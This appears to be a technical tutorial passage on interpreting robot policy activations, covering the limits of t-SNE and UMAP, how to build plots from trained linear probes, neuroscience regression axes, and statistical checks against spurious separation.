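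Distances between clusters on the map are just as unreliable. When the probabilities linking two groups are practically zero, moving the groups further apart in the original space changes nothing that t-SNE is fitted to match. In a well-known demonstration, three clusters of 50 points lie in a row, with the second gap five times as wide as the first. At a perplexity of 50, the map roughly reproduces the gaps, but with 200 points in each cluster, none of the perplexities tested does. Empty space on the map also does not correspond to a region of latent space that activations cannot enter.

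### How a faint difference becomes an island

Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE maps cannot reveal how strongly data are clustered. Their argument starts from what happens when the same number C is added to every squared distance d²:

exp(−(d² + C) / 2σ²) = exp(−C / 2σ²) · exp(−d² / 2σ²).

The extra factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator of p(j|i), so it cancels. Suppose the squared distance is 1 between activations in the same cluster and 9 between activations in different clusters, so the distance between clusters is three times the distance within them. Adding 1,000 to each squared distance gives 1,001 and 1,009. The distances now differ by only 0.4%, yet t-SNE can produce the same maps as before.

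From any clustered data set, one can therefore construct another data set with an arbitrarily low silhouette score and the same possible t-SNE maps. Bergam and colleagues did this with measurements of 2,638 blood cells, and the t-SNE maps of the original and constructed data were hard to tell apart. UMAP's map also kept its general appearance, although some clusters moved. Conversely, tiny changes to the distances can produce completely different maps. Starting from 200 points that were all the same distance apart, the researchers changed the squared distances by no more than about 1% and obtained very different t-SNE maps.

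These constructions need almost as many dimensions as points, a condition that the LIBERO-X recordings meet when each rollout contributes one vector. Bergam and colleagues built their impostors deliberately, so the theorems show that weakly clustered data can produce a map with distinct islands, but not how often real activations are so weakly clustered. The impostors also keep the order of the distances, so the islands still contain genuine neighbours. Independent noise in many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, so it can be useful that t-SNE ignores such a constant.

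Well-separated clusters in latent space tend to appear as islands in a t-SNE map. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, showed that early exaggeration pulls the members of such a cluster together. *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (2018) points out that the shrunken clusters could still overlap, and proves that t-SNE separates them under suitable conditions. However, islands can also appear when the latent space has no well-separated clusters.

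### Missing clusters and hidden outliers

t-SNE can also miss clusters that exist. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE displayed as two islands. They then added a single point at the average of all the others, and the islands disappeared, while the PCA plot hardly changed. If every dimension has variance 1, two points in the same cluster are typically about 63 units apart but only about 45 units from their average. The added point therefore became the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and t-SNE tried to place them all beside it. A researcher who adds the average activation to a map as a reference mark could cause the same damage. UMAP reacted less to one such point, but several could change the shape of its clusters significantly.

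Unusual activations have the opposite problem, because t-SNE draws them as ordinary ones. The probabilities p(j|i) add up to 1 even for an activation thousands of units from all the others, so it always has neighbours and t-SNE pulls it towards them. Bergam and colleagues proved that in a large data set, no finished map can separate one dot from the rest by more than about 3.3 times the diameter of the rest. In practice the gap seldom exceeded 0.2 times that diameter. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records with the normal ones, while PCA kept most of them apart. t-SNE could likewise place a robot failure unlike any other in the recordings inside a cluster of other activations.

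### Perplexity, starting positions and repeated runs

t-SNE generally maps two well-separated clusters to two distinct groups at perplexities between 5 and 50, although the shapes of the groups change with the perplexity. At a perplexity of 2, chance variations within each cluster dominate the map. A perplexity close to the number of points can merge the clusters.

Consecutive policy steps have similar activations, which can make these maps misleading. A one-minute rollout of GR00T contributes 150 steps. At a perplexity of 30, the effective neighbours of a step may be little more than the 15 steps before it and the 15 after it, or six seconds in each direction. The map can then break up into one thread or island per rollout. If the dots are coloured by outcome, each one has a single colour, so the map seems to separate success from failure even if the activations contain no information about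 either. Plotting one activation per rollout avoids this, as does ignoring neighbours from the same rollout.

The final plot depends on the points' starting positions because the algorithm finds a good arrangement near them, which may not be the best one. Different random seeds can put the same clusters in different parts of the plot or split one of them. Starting from the first two principal components makes the coarse layout more repeatable, but that layout also misses whatever those components leave out.

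Repeating the run with different seeds is a useful but limited check. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports that clusters and outliers change from run to run on some data sets, while on others the maps are extremely stable even though they are fitting noise. Agreement between seeds therefore shows only that the layout is reproducible for that data set. The paper also warns that analysts may take a single map as confirmation of what they expected. The risk is greater when they try many perplexities and seeds and publish the map in which the colours separate best. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business often use projections to confirm hypotheses as well as to explore data, in ways that can lead to spurious interpretations.

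### No directions to reuse

A t-SNE map is a table of positions, with no vectors a and b defining its axes. Rotating or mirroring the map leaves all its distances unchanged and fits the data equally well, so its horizontal axis has no meaning of its own. The weighted sums of a linear plot let a reader split a dot's position into contributions from the scene camera, the wrist camera and the instruction, but a t-SNE map does not allow this. It also gives no direction to add to an activation while the robot is running.

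New rollouts are difficult to add to an existing plot. Each extra activation changes the neighbour lists, and rerunning the program moves the old points too. One workaround is to keep the old points fixed and place each new one near its closest neighbours among them, but an activation unlike any of the old ones will still appear beside some of them. Ghojogh and colleagues also describe parametric UMAP, which trains a network to turn activations into positions. The network can place new points immediately, but its mapping is nonlinear, so a step to the right corresponds to a different change in the activation at each place on the plot.

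### The Atari maps

The use of such maps to study policies began with the deep Q-network (DQN), which in 2015 learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen and the score. Its developers recorded the activations of the last hidden layer during 30 minutes of human play and two hours of the network's own play in Space Invaders, and plotted them with t-SNE. Dots from the two kinds of play overlapped, which they took as a sign that the network's representations also work for situations reached by other players. This is a reasonable use of t-SNE because it relies on which activations are neighbours. But human and network play also produce similar screens, so part of the overlap could come from the images.

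Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, used such maps to describe what a DQN does. For each of three games, they recorded 120,000 game states with 512 numbers per state, reduced these to 50 with PCA and then ran t-SNE. The t-SNE map therefore could not show any distinction outside those 50 components. They coloured the dots by the network's estimate of future reward and by hand-coded features, such as the position of the ball. Clicking on a dot displayed the matching screen.

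In Breakout, where a player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, Zahavy and colleagues found clusters of states in which the network was digging a tunnel through the left side of the wall. Other clusters came from after the tunnel was open, some with the ball above the bricks and some with it below. Arrows between successive states showed that the network stayed in the digging clusters once it entered them, until the tunnel was finished. The researchers interpreted this as a hierarchy, with one skill for digging and another for keeping the ball above the wall. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the main divisions followed the oxygen level and whether the player had collected a diver.

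The map only placed similar activations together. The researchers used the colours and screens to see what the states in each group had in common, and they inferred the hierarchy from the order in which the network visited the states, which t-SNE never receives. An anonymous reviewer for ICML, the conference that published the first version, complained that the paper seemed to assume the clustered colours had an intuitive meaning, or that readers already knew this type of plot.

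Zahavy and colleagues later replaced the manual grouping with an algorithm, which recovered most of the hierarchy in Breakout. This is only weak confirmation, because the algorithm's inputs were the two t-SNE coordinates and the estimated reward, so any distortion in the map affected both analyses. The algorithm also measured distances in the map, including those between islands. Running it on the original activations would have been a more independent test. The researchers tried this but preferred the t-SNE coordinates because using them was fast and gave nice results.

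One Breakout cluster is more persuasive. A bug sometimes let the ball through a nearly finished tunnel, and these states formed a separate cluster. The researchers concluded that the network represents how the game works and not only its pixels. The cluster alone doesn't establish this, since the unfinished tunnel is visible on the screen. But the network's reward estimates are separate evidence, because they were as high for these states as for states with a finished tunnel.

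### One policy drawn with three methods

*Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) is one of the few papers to compare t-SNE, UMAP and PCA on the same policy. The researchers generated 1,012 simulated robots, of which 348 were humanoids, 332 had four legs and 332 had six. They trained a single policy to make about 80% of them walk. For every robot, including those held out of training, they then plotted the vector from which the policy computes the robot's joint commands.

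PCA, t-SNE and UMAP all separate the three body types. Within each type, t-SNE also forms large clusters by the number of knees per leg, from zero to three, and many smaller ones by the robots' proportions and joint limits. The researchers describe these finer clusters as less pronounced and more cramped in the PCA and UMAP plots. The plots may not be fully comparable, because the caption for PCA and UMAP describes the vectors as combinations of the joint descriptions, while the text describes them as the same vectors used in the t-SNE map.

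The separation of body types is convincing because it appears in the PCA plot, and a linear projection cannot exaggerate distances. The finer islands show that robots with similar bodies have neighbouring activations, but not that the policy treats the groups very differently, because t-SNE enlarges small local differences. Such differences were inevitable here because the researchers built the robots from a short list of fixed values, such as three overall sizes and three ranges of knee movement, and the policy receives a description of each body as an input. Distinct islands could therefore reflect the list of designs as much as anything the policy learned.

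### Classes and clusters

People often grade a map by whether its islands match the labels, but classes and clusters need not coincide.

A class can be perfectly separable without forming a distinct cluster in the plot. For example, successes and failures might differ by one unit in a single direction while both spread evenly over 20 units in each of 300 others. The squared distance between two activations then averages 20,000 and typically varies by about 1,400 either way, but being in different classes adds only 1. About half of a failure's nearest neighbours are therefore successes. t-SNE and UMAP work from neighbours, so neither can separate the classes, whatever the perplexity or seed.

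An island in a t-SNE plot may be only part of a class, or it may contain several classes. *A Critical Note on the Evaluation of Clustering Algorithms* (2019) describes a data set in which the class labelled "abnormal" splits into two dense regions under t-SNE. PCA also splits the class, into one large region and two small ones. A robot policy's failures could easily split in the same way, since dropping an object and reaching for the wrong one have little in common except that both are labelled failures.

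*Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) tests how well labels match clusters by comparing the labels with the connections between neighbouring points. In one example, six classes may form only three clusters, because three classes mix with one another, two others mix together, and the sixth is fairly separate. A map showing six separate groups would have misrepresented those data. The paper also warns against grading maps by the silhouette score of the labels, which favours high perplexities.

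*Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis* (2021) notes that most existing studies comparing projections rely on coloured scatterplots rather than single-colour ones. Colours help a viewer see classes even where the dots form no separate groups, so a method can score well without revealing any clusters. Drawing the map in one colour first shows which groups a viewer would pick out without the labels.

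## Building a plane from trained probes

A linear probe trained to predict failure provides an axis related to that outcome, because its failure score rises fastest in the direction of its weight vector. PCA's axes may be unrelated to success or failure, and a t-SNE map has no axes to reuse. Plotting a plane requires a second axis alongside the probe's, and the choice of both axes affects what the positions of the dots mean.

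### From rollouts to dots

The procedure starts by splitting the rollouts into a training set and a held-out set. Consecutive policy steps are so similar that splitting individual steps at random would put near copies of the held-out steps in the training set. Researchers may also want to weight the steps so that every rollout counts equally, since a long failure otherwise contributes far more steps than a quick success.

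Researchers then decide which steps to label as failure. Podolinsky and colleagues compared four ways of doing this when they trained VLA-TuG. They chose to label every step of a failed rollout before the decisive mistake as failure and to leave later steps out of training. On LIBERO-X, the alternatives lowered their measure of early detection by 24% to 50% on average. The worst alternative labelled a short window before the mistake and everything after it as failure. Steps after a mistake might show an object lying on the floor, so a probe trained on them partly learns to recognise accidents that have already happened. VLA-TuG is not a linear probe, but the choice of labels would probably change the direction of a linear axis for the same reason.

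Fitting the probe gives a weight vector w and a number c. Dividing w by its length gives the axis, a = w/|w|. This keeps distances along the axis in the units of the latent space. If w = (3, 4) and c = −10, then |w| = 5, a = (0.6, 0.8), and the boundary w·x + c = 0 becomes a·x = 2. After choosing a second axis b, the researchers subtract the training average from each held-out activation and plot it at y = (a·x, b·x).

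If the probe was fitted to activations centred in the same way, its boundary is a vertical line at −c/|w|. The probe's accuracy is the share of held-out dots on the correct side of that line, and the dots' left-to-right order determines its ROC-AUC. The training dots would look better separated because the probe overfits to them.

### Three ways to compute the axis

Write μ_F and μ_S for the average training activations of failures and successes. The simplest axis runs from one average to the other:

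w = μ_F − μ_S.

This mean-difference axis takes no account of how the activations vary within each class. Linear discriminant analysis does, through the within-class covariance matrix V, which researchers compute like the matrix C in PCA except that they subtract each point's own class average. The discriminant axis is

w = V⁻¹(μ_F − μ_S).

Among all directions, it maximises the ratio

(w·(μ_F − μ_S))² / wᵀVw,

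the squared distance between the class averages along w divided by the variance within the classes. Multiplying by V⁻¹ reduces the weight of directions in which both classes vary widely and increases the weight of directions in which they vary little.

Logistic regression fits a probability instead. It models the chance that activation x belongs to a failure as

P(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + c))),

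and searches for the w and c that minimise

−Σ [ yᵢ log P(xᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − P(xᵢ)) ],

where yᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Points far on the correct side of the boundary add almost nothing to this sum, so the points near the boundary or on the wrong side largely determine the axis. If both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, logistic regression and discriminant analysis approach the same direction as the data grow.

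With thousands of dimensions, both methods need some restraint. If there are fewer training points than dimensions, V has no inverse. A common remedy is to add a constant α to each diagonal entry, which gives

w = (V + αI)⁻¹(μ_F − μ_S).

A very large α gives the mean-difference axis, and a very small one gives the discriminant axis. In logistic regression, when some boundary separates the training points perfectly, scaling up its w and c always lowers the sum, so the weights grow without limit. Adding a penalty on |w|² prevents this.

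### An accurate axis can point away from the difference

Suppose each activation consists of two numbers and belongs to one of two equally large classes. Within each class, the two numbers are jointly normal, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The class averages differ by 2 on the first number and are the same on the second.

The mean-difference axis is (1, 0). The averages lie two standard deviations apart along it, so a boundary halfway between them classifies 84.1% of the points correctly. The discriminant axis is proportional to (1, −0.9), which is 42 degrees away. Along x₁ − 0.9x₂ the averages still differ by 2, but the variance within each class is only

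1 + 0.81 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19.

The averages are now 4.6 standard deviations apart, and the boundary classifies 98.9% correctly. The second number contains no information about the class by itself, but it rises and falls with the noise in the first number, so subtracting most of it cancels most of that noise.

The improvement depends on the correlation. If the two numbers were uncorrelated in a new task, subtracting the second would add noise instead of removing it:

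| Axis | Angle from the mean difference | Correct, correlation 0.9 | Correct, correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0° | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Discriminant with α = 1 | 24° | 94.5% | 81.9% |
| Discriminant | 42° | 98.9% | 77.1% |

The weights of an accurate axis are therefore a poor description of how failures differ from successes. Imagine that the first number rises when the grip slips and when the scene is bright, while the second rises only with brightness. Failures and successes are equally bright on average, but a reader who saw the weight of −0.9 might conclude that the robot fails in dark scenes. The researcher can recover the actual difference by multiplying the axis by V, since V(1, −0.9) = (0.19, 0), which points along the first number alone. Steering the policy by pushing an activation along the discriminant axis would also lower the brightness number.

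### How far the axes differ in practice

In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) measured the angles between such axes in large language models. They trained probes, mainly on activations from Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, to tell rhetorical questions from genuine ones in Twitter and Reddit posts. They compared the mean-difference axis with the axes from logistic regression and from a linear support vector machine, which fits a boundary with a wide margin on both sides.

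The two trained probes had almost identical directions, but the mean-difference axis was often far from both. On the Twitter posts, the cosine between the mean-difference axis and the trained axes was mostly below 0.7, an angle of more than 45 degrees. The trained probes were also more accurate there, with a ROC-AUC of 0.85 to 0.9, compared with about 0.8 for the mean difference in the deeper layers. On the Reddit posts, all three were about equally accurate, but the cosine was only about 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees.

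Axes with similar accuracy can also order the points differently. Yao and colleagues compared the fifth of the posts that each method ranked as most rhetorical. The mean difference and the trained probes had roughly 40% of these posts in common, compared with the 20% expected from two unrelated rankings. Which posts appear at the right-hand edge of a plot can therefore depend heavily on the method, even when the classes look equally well separated.

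The axes also depended on the training data. The cosine between axes trained on Twitter and on Reddit was only 0.2 to 0.4, although each axis still achieved a ROC-AUC of 0.7 to 0.8 on the other dataset. The researchers ranked the Reddit posts along both mean-difference axes. The top posts on the Reddit axis were long arguments in which a rhetorical question introduces the next point. On the Twitter axis, short exclamations ranked high, and a post that asked genuine questions came second. Calling either one "the rhetorical axis" would hide this difference. An axis trained on dropped objects and another trained on wrong targets could likewise both separate failures from successes while measuring different things.

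### Choosing the second axis

Discriminant analysis finds the directions along which class averages vary most relative to the variation within classes. Two averages lie on a line and three lie in a plane, so K classes yield at most K − 1 axes. A label with two values therefore yields only one axis, and the plot's other axis needs another source.

One way to get more classes is to divide the failures into types. Three classes, such as successes, missed grasps and wrong placements, would give exactly two axes. Podolinsky and colleagues labelled ten types of failure, enough for ten axes if successes form an eleventh class. But such a plane may separate the classes less well on new tasks. In one arrangement, VLA-TuG identified the right failure type at its first alarm in 34.2% of cases on familiar tasks and 25.5% on unseen ones, where random guessing would score 14.3%. These figures are averages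 over the types, so common types do not dominate.

A probe for another label gives an axis that is easier to interpret. Bhardwaj and colleagues labelled each step of a successful run with the share of time remaining, 1 − t/T, where t is the step and T is the length of the run. Their linear probe explained 83% of the variance of this label in successful runs kept for evaluation. A plot with remaining time on the vertical axis and a failure score on the horizontal axis could show whether successful and failed runs separate early or late in a task. But the remaining-time probe was trained only on successful runs, so the height of a failed run's dot is an extrapolation. Much of the remaining-time axis also reflects the images. A probe on PaliGemma, the vision-language model on which π0.5 is built, explained 69% of the variance, although PaliGemma had not been trained on robot actions.

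If no other label is available, researchers can use the largest remaining principal component as the second axis. They subtract each activation's component along the probe axis a, leaving x − (a·x)a, and run PCA on the result. In the 100-dimensional example from the discussion of PCA, axis 3 separates the classes and axis 1 has the most variance. The plane formed by these two axes explains 46% of the variance instead of 55%, but it shows the classes as two separate tall clouds, side by side.

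A random direction is useful when the vertical axis only needs to spread the dots out. In 6,144 dimensions, it is almost perpendicular to the probe axis, with a typical cosine of about 0.013, and it rarely separates the classes much. In the 100-dimensional example, the class averages would typically lie about a quarter of a standard deviation apart along it, so any clear gap must come from the probe axis.

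A less useful option is to remove the probe axis and train a second probe for the same label. In the two-number example, the direction perpendicular to the discriminant axis still classifies about 69% of the points correctly, but it is not a second, independent sign of failure. Combining it with the first axis does not improve the classification, because the discriminant score already contains all the information the two numbers give about the class.

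### When the axes are not perpendicular

Two probes trained for different labels rarely have perpendicular weight vectors, and plotting their scores at right angles slants the cloud. Suppose the activations vary equally in every direction, with variance v, and let θ be the angle between the unit vectors a and b. The covariance of the two coordinates is v(a·b), and each coordinate has variance v. Their correlation is therefore

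a·b = cos θ.

When the two probe directions are 60 degrees apart, the correlation between the plotted coordinates is 0.5, and the cloud of points is about 1.7 times as long as it is wide. If the axes measured failure and remaining time, a reader might infer that the policy tends to fail early, even though the slant comes entirely from the angle between the probes.

The plot can also exaggerate distances, which is impossible with perpendicular axes of length one. If the step from one activation to another points midway between a and b, it adds to both coordinates, and the plot stretches it by a factor of √(1 + cos θ), where θ is the angle between a and b. The step appears 22% longer when θ is 60 degrees, and the increase approaches 41% as the axes become parallel.

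Orthogonalising solves both problems by removing from the second axis its part along the first:

b′ = (b − (a·b)a) / |b − (a·b)a|.

The plane stays the same, but the meaning of the vertical coordinate changes. The original score is a mixture,

b·x = cos θ (a·x) + sin θ (b′·x),

so the height of a dot no longer shows the progress score. It shows only the part of that score which the failure axis does not account for. The order matters as well, since starting with b would have kept the progress axis and changed the failure axis. When the probes are nearly parallel, b′ depends on the small difference between them. At a cosine of 0.98, that difference is only a fifth as long as b, so errors in estimating b become about five times larger relative to it. One way to keep both meanings visible is to plot the perpendicular coordinates and draw the original b as a slanted arrow across them.

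Perpendicular axes do not guarantee uncorrelated coordinates, because real activations vary more in some directions than in others. The general formula for the correlation is

aᵀCb / √(aᵀCa · bᵀCb),

where C is the covariance matrix of the plotted points. In the two-number example, the discriminant axis (1, −0.9) is far from perpendicular to the second number's own axis, (0, 1). Yet within each class the two coordinates have a correlation of zero. A slant in a probe plane is therefore hard to interpret without knowing both the angle between the axes and the covariance of the activations.

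### Training the probe on principal components

Researchers often run PCA first and train the probe on the leading components, which leaves it fewer weights to overfit. Let P be a matrix whose k rows are the top components and m the training average. The reduced activation is z = P(x − m), and the probe computes u·z + c with k weights. Substituting for z gives

w = Pᵀu,

so a vector w in the original latent space produces exactly the same ranking. If the researchers also standardised the components, they must divide each entry of u by that component's standard deviation before mapping it back.

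The resulting axis cannot capture any information in the directions that PCA discarded. In the two-number example, the first component explains 84% of the total variance. Keeping only that component lowers the accuracy of the mean-difference method from 84.1% to 74.0% and that of the discriminant method from 98.9% to 74.0%. Discriminant analysis loses more because it had relied on a direction with little noise.

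This weakens one justification for the shortcut. Yao and colleagues trained their probes on 64 principal components. They compared mean-difference axes with and without PCA and found that the ROC-AUC changed by less than 0.01. They did not report the same comparison for the trained probes, arguing that the 64th component explains well below 1% of the variance and that later ones would add little. But thousands of small components can add up to a substantial share of the variance, and a trained probe may benefit from directions with little variance. A more direct check would be to increase the number of components until accuracy on separate validation rollouts stops improving.

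### Labels that no linear axis can capture

Some labels are present in the activations but not along any single direction, as in the earlier case of three clusters in a row. Suppose one number measures grip strength. Successes lie between −1 and 1, and failures are split equally between values below −1, where the object is dropped, and values above 1, where it is crushed. The two classes have the same average, so the mean-difference and discriminant formulas both give a vector of zeros. Logistic regression trained on a large sample also finds weights close to zero. Yet the number's absolute value classifies every point correctly.

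A plot along that number would show the pattern, but no linear probe for failure would select it as an axis. Researchers can look for such cases by training a small nonlinear network on the same activations and comparing it with the linear probe on held-out rollouts. If the network does much better, the activations contain information about failure that the linear axis misses. The network's success is weaker evidence about the policy, however, because a flexible probe can compute a label from information that the policy never combined.

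The evidence from robot policies on this point is mixed. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared their linear progress probe with a small nonlinear network from *SAFE*, using the same π0.5 activations. The linear probe's monitor ranked whole rollouts almost as well as the network (ROC-AUC of 0.909 against 0.930), but the gap was larger for individual steps (0.788 against 0.894). The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of nonlinearity, because only the network was trained on failed runs.

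VLA-TuG is nonlinear as well. It has 6.6 million parameters and a recurrent layer that combines all the steps so far, so no single vector in GR00T's latent space reproduces its failure score. Just before the final squashing function, it takes a weighted sum of 64 hidden numbers, and those weights could serve as a probe axis. But the plot would show VLA-TuG's own features rather than GR00T's activations.

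### Regression axes in neuroscience

Neuroscientists were building planes from labels before VLAs existed. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) recorded neural activity in two monkeys as they watched moving coloured dots. A cue indicated whether to judge the motion or the colour, and the monkeys answered by looking at one of two targets. Single neurons responded to mixtures of motion, colour, cue and upcoming choice, so the researchers looked for directions in the activity of 1,402 units, most of them recorded in separate sessions.

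The researchers used a method called targeted dimensionality reduction. They first reduced noise with PCA, keeping 12 components, and then fitted each unit's firing rate as a weighted sum of the four task variables. The weights for choice, one per unit, formed the choice axis. The researchers obtained the other three axes the same way, then made all four perpendicular. Each axis combined several principal components, so no single component would have isolated one variable.

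The plots changed the explanation of how the monkeys ignored irrelevant information. Motion pushed the activity along the motion axis even when the monkeys were judging colour, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the brain filters out the irrelevant signal before it reaches this area. The axes were also reproducible when Mante and colleagues repeated the analysis on two separate halves of the trials, and the average responses from one half explained 94% of the variance in the other.

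Orthogonalising axes can make a signal look weaker than it is. In one monkey, the colour and choice weights were strongly correlated, so the colour axis explained little of the variance after the researchers made the axes perpendicular. The colour signal mostly overlapped with the choice signal, but a reader who saw only the short spread along the colour axis might think that the area barely responded to colour.

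This regression predicts activity from labels, the reverse of a probe. With a single label coded 0 or 1, each unit's weight is the difference between its class averages, so the method gives the mean-difference axis. With several labels, it measures the effect of each while holding the others fixed. *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex* (2025) uses seven variables in the regression, including the trial number, to find axes for only two of them. Adding task identity and elapsed time to a regression on robot activations would keep simple differences between tasks or stages from shaping the failure axis.

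*A context-free model of savings in motor learning* (2026) also applies the method to a recurrent network that controls movement in a simulated reaching task. It fits a regression between the network's activity 340 milliseconds before the go signal and the force at the end of the arm 90 milliseconds after it. A force in a plane has two components, so the regression provides both axes of a plot with no need to invent a second label.

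One axis per label may be too few. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, found that the same brain area represents choice, cue and sensory information in several dimensions each, and that the activity rotates later in the decision. An axis fitted at one moment could therefore miss part of the signal at another. Mante and colleagues had tested for this by fitting new motion, colour and cue axes at each time step, and these explained about as much variance as the fixed ones. Such axes are also only correlational, as *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks* (2025) points out.

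### One axis for each class

Hoyt and Owen (2021), in *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*, used labels differently. They studied a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories, and computed one axis per category, the first principal component of that category's activations. The axis for cars therefore shows how cars differ from one another. Unlike a classifier's weight vector, it is not chosen to separate cars from other categories, such as trucks.

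In early layers the car and truck axes are almost parallel, so plotting one against the other produces a narrow, slanted cloud, as the cosine formula predicts for isotropic data. By layer 18 the axes are nearly perpendicular, but the two groups of points still overlap heavily. The groups separate clearly around layer 30. Trucks tend to have positive values on the car axis at that layer but negative values by layer 46, which suggests that the layers in between push the two categories apart.

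The car and truck axes are nearly parallel in the early layers, but the network may still distinguish the two classes there. In the 100-dimensional example, both classes vary most along axis 1, so their class-specific axes would be identical, yet a linear probe separates them well. Hoyt and Owen also trained a logistic regression at each layer, and by layer 18 it classified all its training images correctly despite the overlap in the car–truck plot. Overfitting may explain part of that perfect score, since accuracy on test images kept rising until layer 30.

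Their approach is not limited to K − 1 axes, because each category supplies its own. In the network's final output, however, the ten numbers always add up to one, so the ten axes span at most nine dimensions. For animated views that move from one pair of categories to another, the researchers orthogonalised the axes so that non-perpendicular axes would not distort the clouds. In layers 46 and 50, the car and truck clouds still appeared to point more than 90 degrees apart after this correction, so plotting skewed axes at right angles did not cause the obtuse angle.

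## Checking that a visible separation is not an artefact

Any axis fitted to labels, such as a probe axis, tends to separate the training points even when the labels are random, so a gap in a probe plane needs checking before it counts as evidence about the policy. PCA and t-SNE plots also need checking, because a network can arrange its inputs neatly without having learned anything.

### How an axis separates pure noise

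Suppose we draw 600 points in 6,144 dimensions, with every coordinate drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 1, and label 300 of them "failure" and 300 "success" at random. Because the labels are unrelated to the points, the mean-difference axis, w = μ_F − μ_S, reflects only sampling noise.

Each class average is the mean of 300 draws, so each of its coordinates has variance 1/300. The difference between the two averages has variance 2/300 in each coordinate, which is 4/n for n = 600 points. Adding up d coordinates gives a squared length of about 4d/n, so

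|w| ≈ 2√(d/n) = 2√(6,144/600) = 6.4.

This length is the distance between the class averages along the axis. The points of each class spread around their average with a standard deviation of about 1, so the plot shows two clouds 6.4 standard deviations apart. A boundary halfway between them misclassifies fewer than one point in a thousand. The averages typically differ by only 0.08 in any single coordinate, but the axis combines 6,144 of these chance differences so that they all widen the gap.

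Fresh points from the same distribution show no gap. Their coordinates are independent of w, so both classes land around the same position and the ROC-AUC is 0.5.

Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, which shrinks the false gap. If λ₁, …, λ_d are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, an effective dimension takes the place of d in the formula:

D = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²).

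D equals d when all the eigenvalues are equal and approaches 1 when one dominates. With D = 60, the gap for 600 random points would be only about 0.6 standard deviations. Logistic regression and discriminant analysis can still produce a larger gap, because they can put large weights on directions with little variance.

### Counting the labellings a flat boundary can produce

For a probe that is free to use every direction, there is an exact count of how often random labels are separable. A set of N points has 2ᴺ possible labellings with two classes. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many of them a flat boundary can produce, building on several earlier proofs. The points must be in general position, which means that no flat surface contains more of them than it has to. In d dimensions, the number of separable labellings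 is then

2 × [ (N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d) ].

The proof adds the points one at a time. Every separable labelling of the old points extends to the new point in at least one way, because the new point falls on one side of the boundary or the other. It extends in both ways only if some separating boundary can pass through the new point, since a slight tilt then moves the point to either side. Forcing the boundary through a fixed point costs it one dimension of freedom. If L(N, d) is the number of separable labellings, this gives

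L(N+1, d) = L(N, d) + L(N, d−1),

and applying the rule repeatedly produces the sum above.

A straight line on a sheet of paper, where d = 2, can produce all 8 labellings of three points, 14 of the 16 labellings of four points, and 32 of the 64 labellings of six points. In d dimensions, every labelling of up to d + 1 points is separable, and so are exactly half of the labellings of 2(d + 1) points. For 6,144 dimensions, these numbers are 6,145 and 12,290 points. The share of labellings that are separable falls abruptly, from 99.6% at 12,000 points to 0.3% at 12,600.

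The same count explains why a perfect boundary can be useless on new data. With no more points than dimensions, adding one more point still leaves every labelling separable. So boundaries that perfectly separate the existing points can disagree about whether any given new point is a failure or a success. Cover notes that this analysis leaves out two things that help in practice: real categories bunch together, and training procedures tend to place the boundary in the middle of the gap.

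Activations often lie close to a surface with fewer dimensions than the latent space. Häberle and Bölcskei point out in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) that such data are usually not in general position, and they extend the count to cover them. In the simplest case, where the points lie in a flat subspace, the subspace's dimension replaces d, as *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) also explains. Reducing activations to 64 principal components before training a probe, as Yao and colleagues did, therefore lowers the two thresholds to 65 and 130 points. High explained variance in a few components doesn't lower them by itself. If 29 components hold 90% of the variance, an unrestrained probe can still use all the directions that hold the other 10%.

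### Why steps are not independent points

Cover's probabilities assume that each point gets its own random label, but all the steps in a rollout share one label and have similar activations. Perfect separation is therefore weaker evidence of a real difference than it would be if each point were labelled independently. For example, 82 one-minute rollouts of GR00T, at 150 policy steps per minute, yield 12,300 points. That is just past the number at which a perfect boundary for independent random labels becomes less likely than not, but these points have only 82 independently assigned labels.

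Suppose that half the variance lies between rollouts and half between the steps of a rollout. If all the steps of a rollout are equally correlated, 150 of them determine a class average about as precisely as two independent points would, because

150 / (1 + 149 × 0.5) ≈ 2.

If 82 rollouts are randomly labelled as 41 failures and 41 successes, and variance is equal in all 6,144 dimensions, the mean-difference axis shows a false gap of about 12 standard deviations. The formula 2√(d/n) with n = 12,300 would have predicted 1.4. Held-out steps from the same rollouts would show almost the same false gap, while new rollouts would show none.

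### Held-out rollouts and held-out tasks

The first check is to score the axis on held-out rollouts, which rules out a gap that comes only from fitting noise. The score has a sampling error of its own. If an axis carries no information, its ROC-AUC on m failed and k successful rollouts has a standard deviation of

√( (m + k + 1) / (12mk) ).

With ten rollouts in each class, the standard error of the AUC at chance level is 0.13, so an AUC of 0.7 is weak evidence of separation. With a hundred in each class, it is 0.04. These figures count each rollout once, with a single score, because counting every step would make the standard error look far too small.

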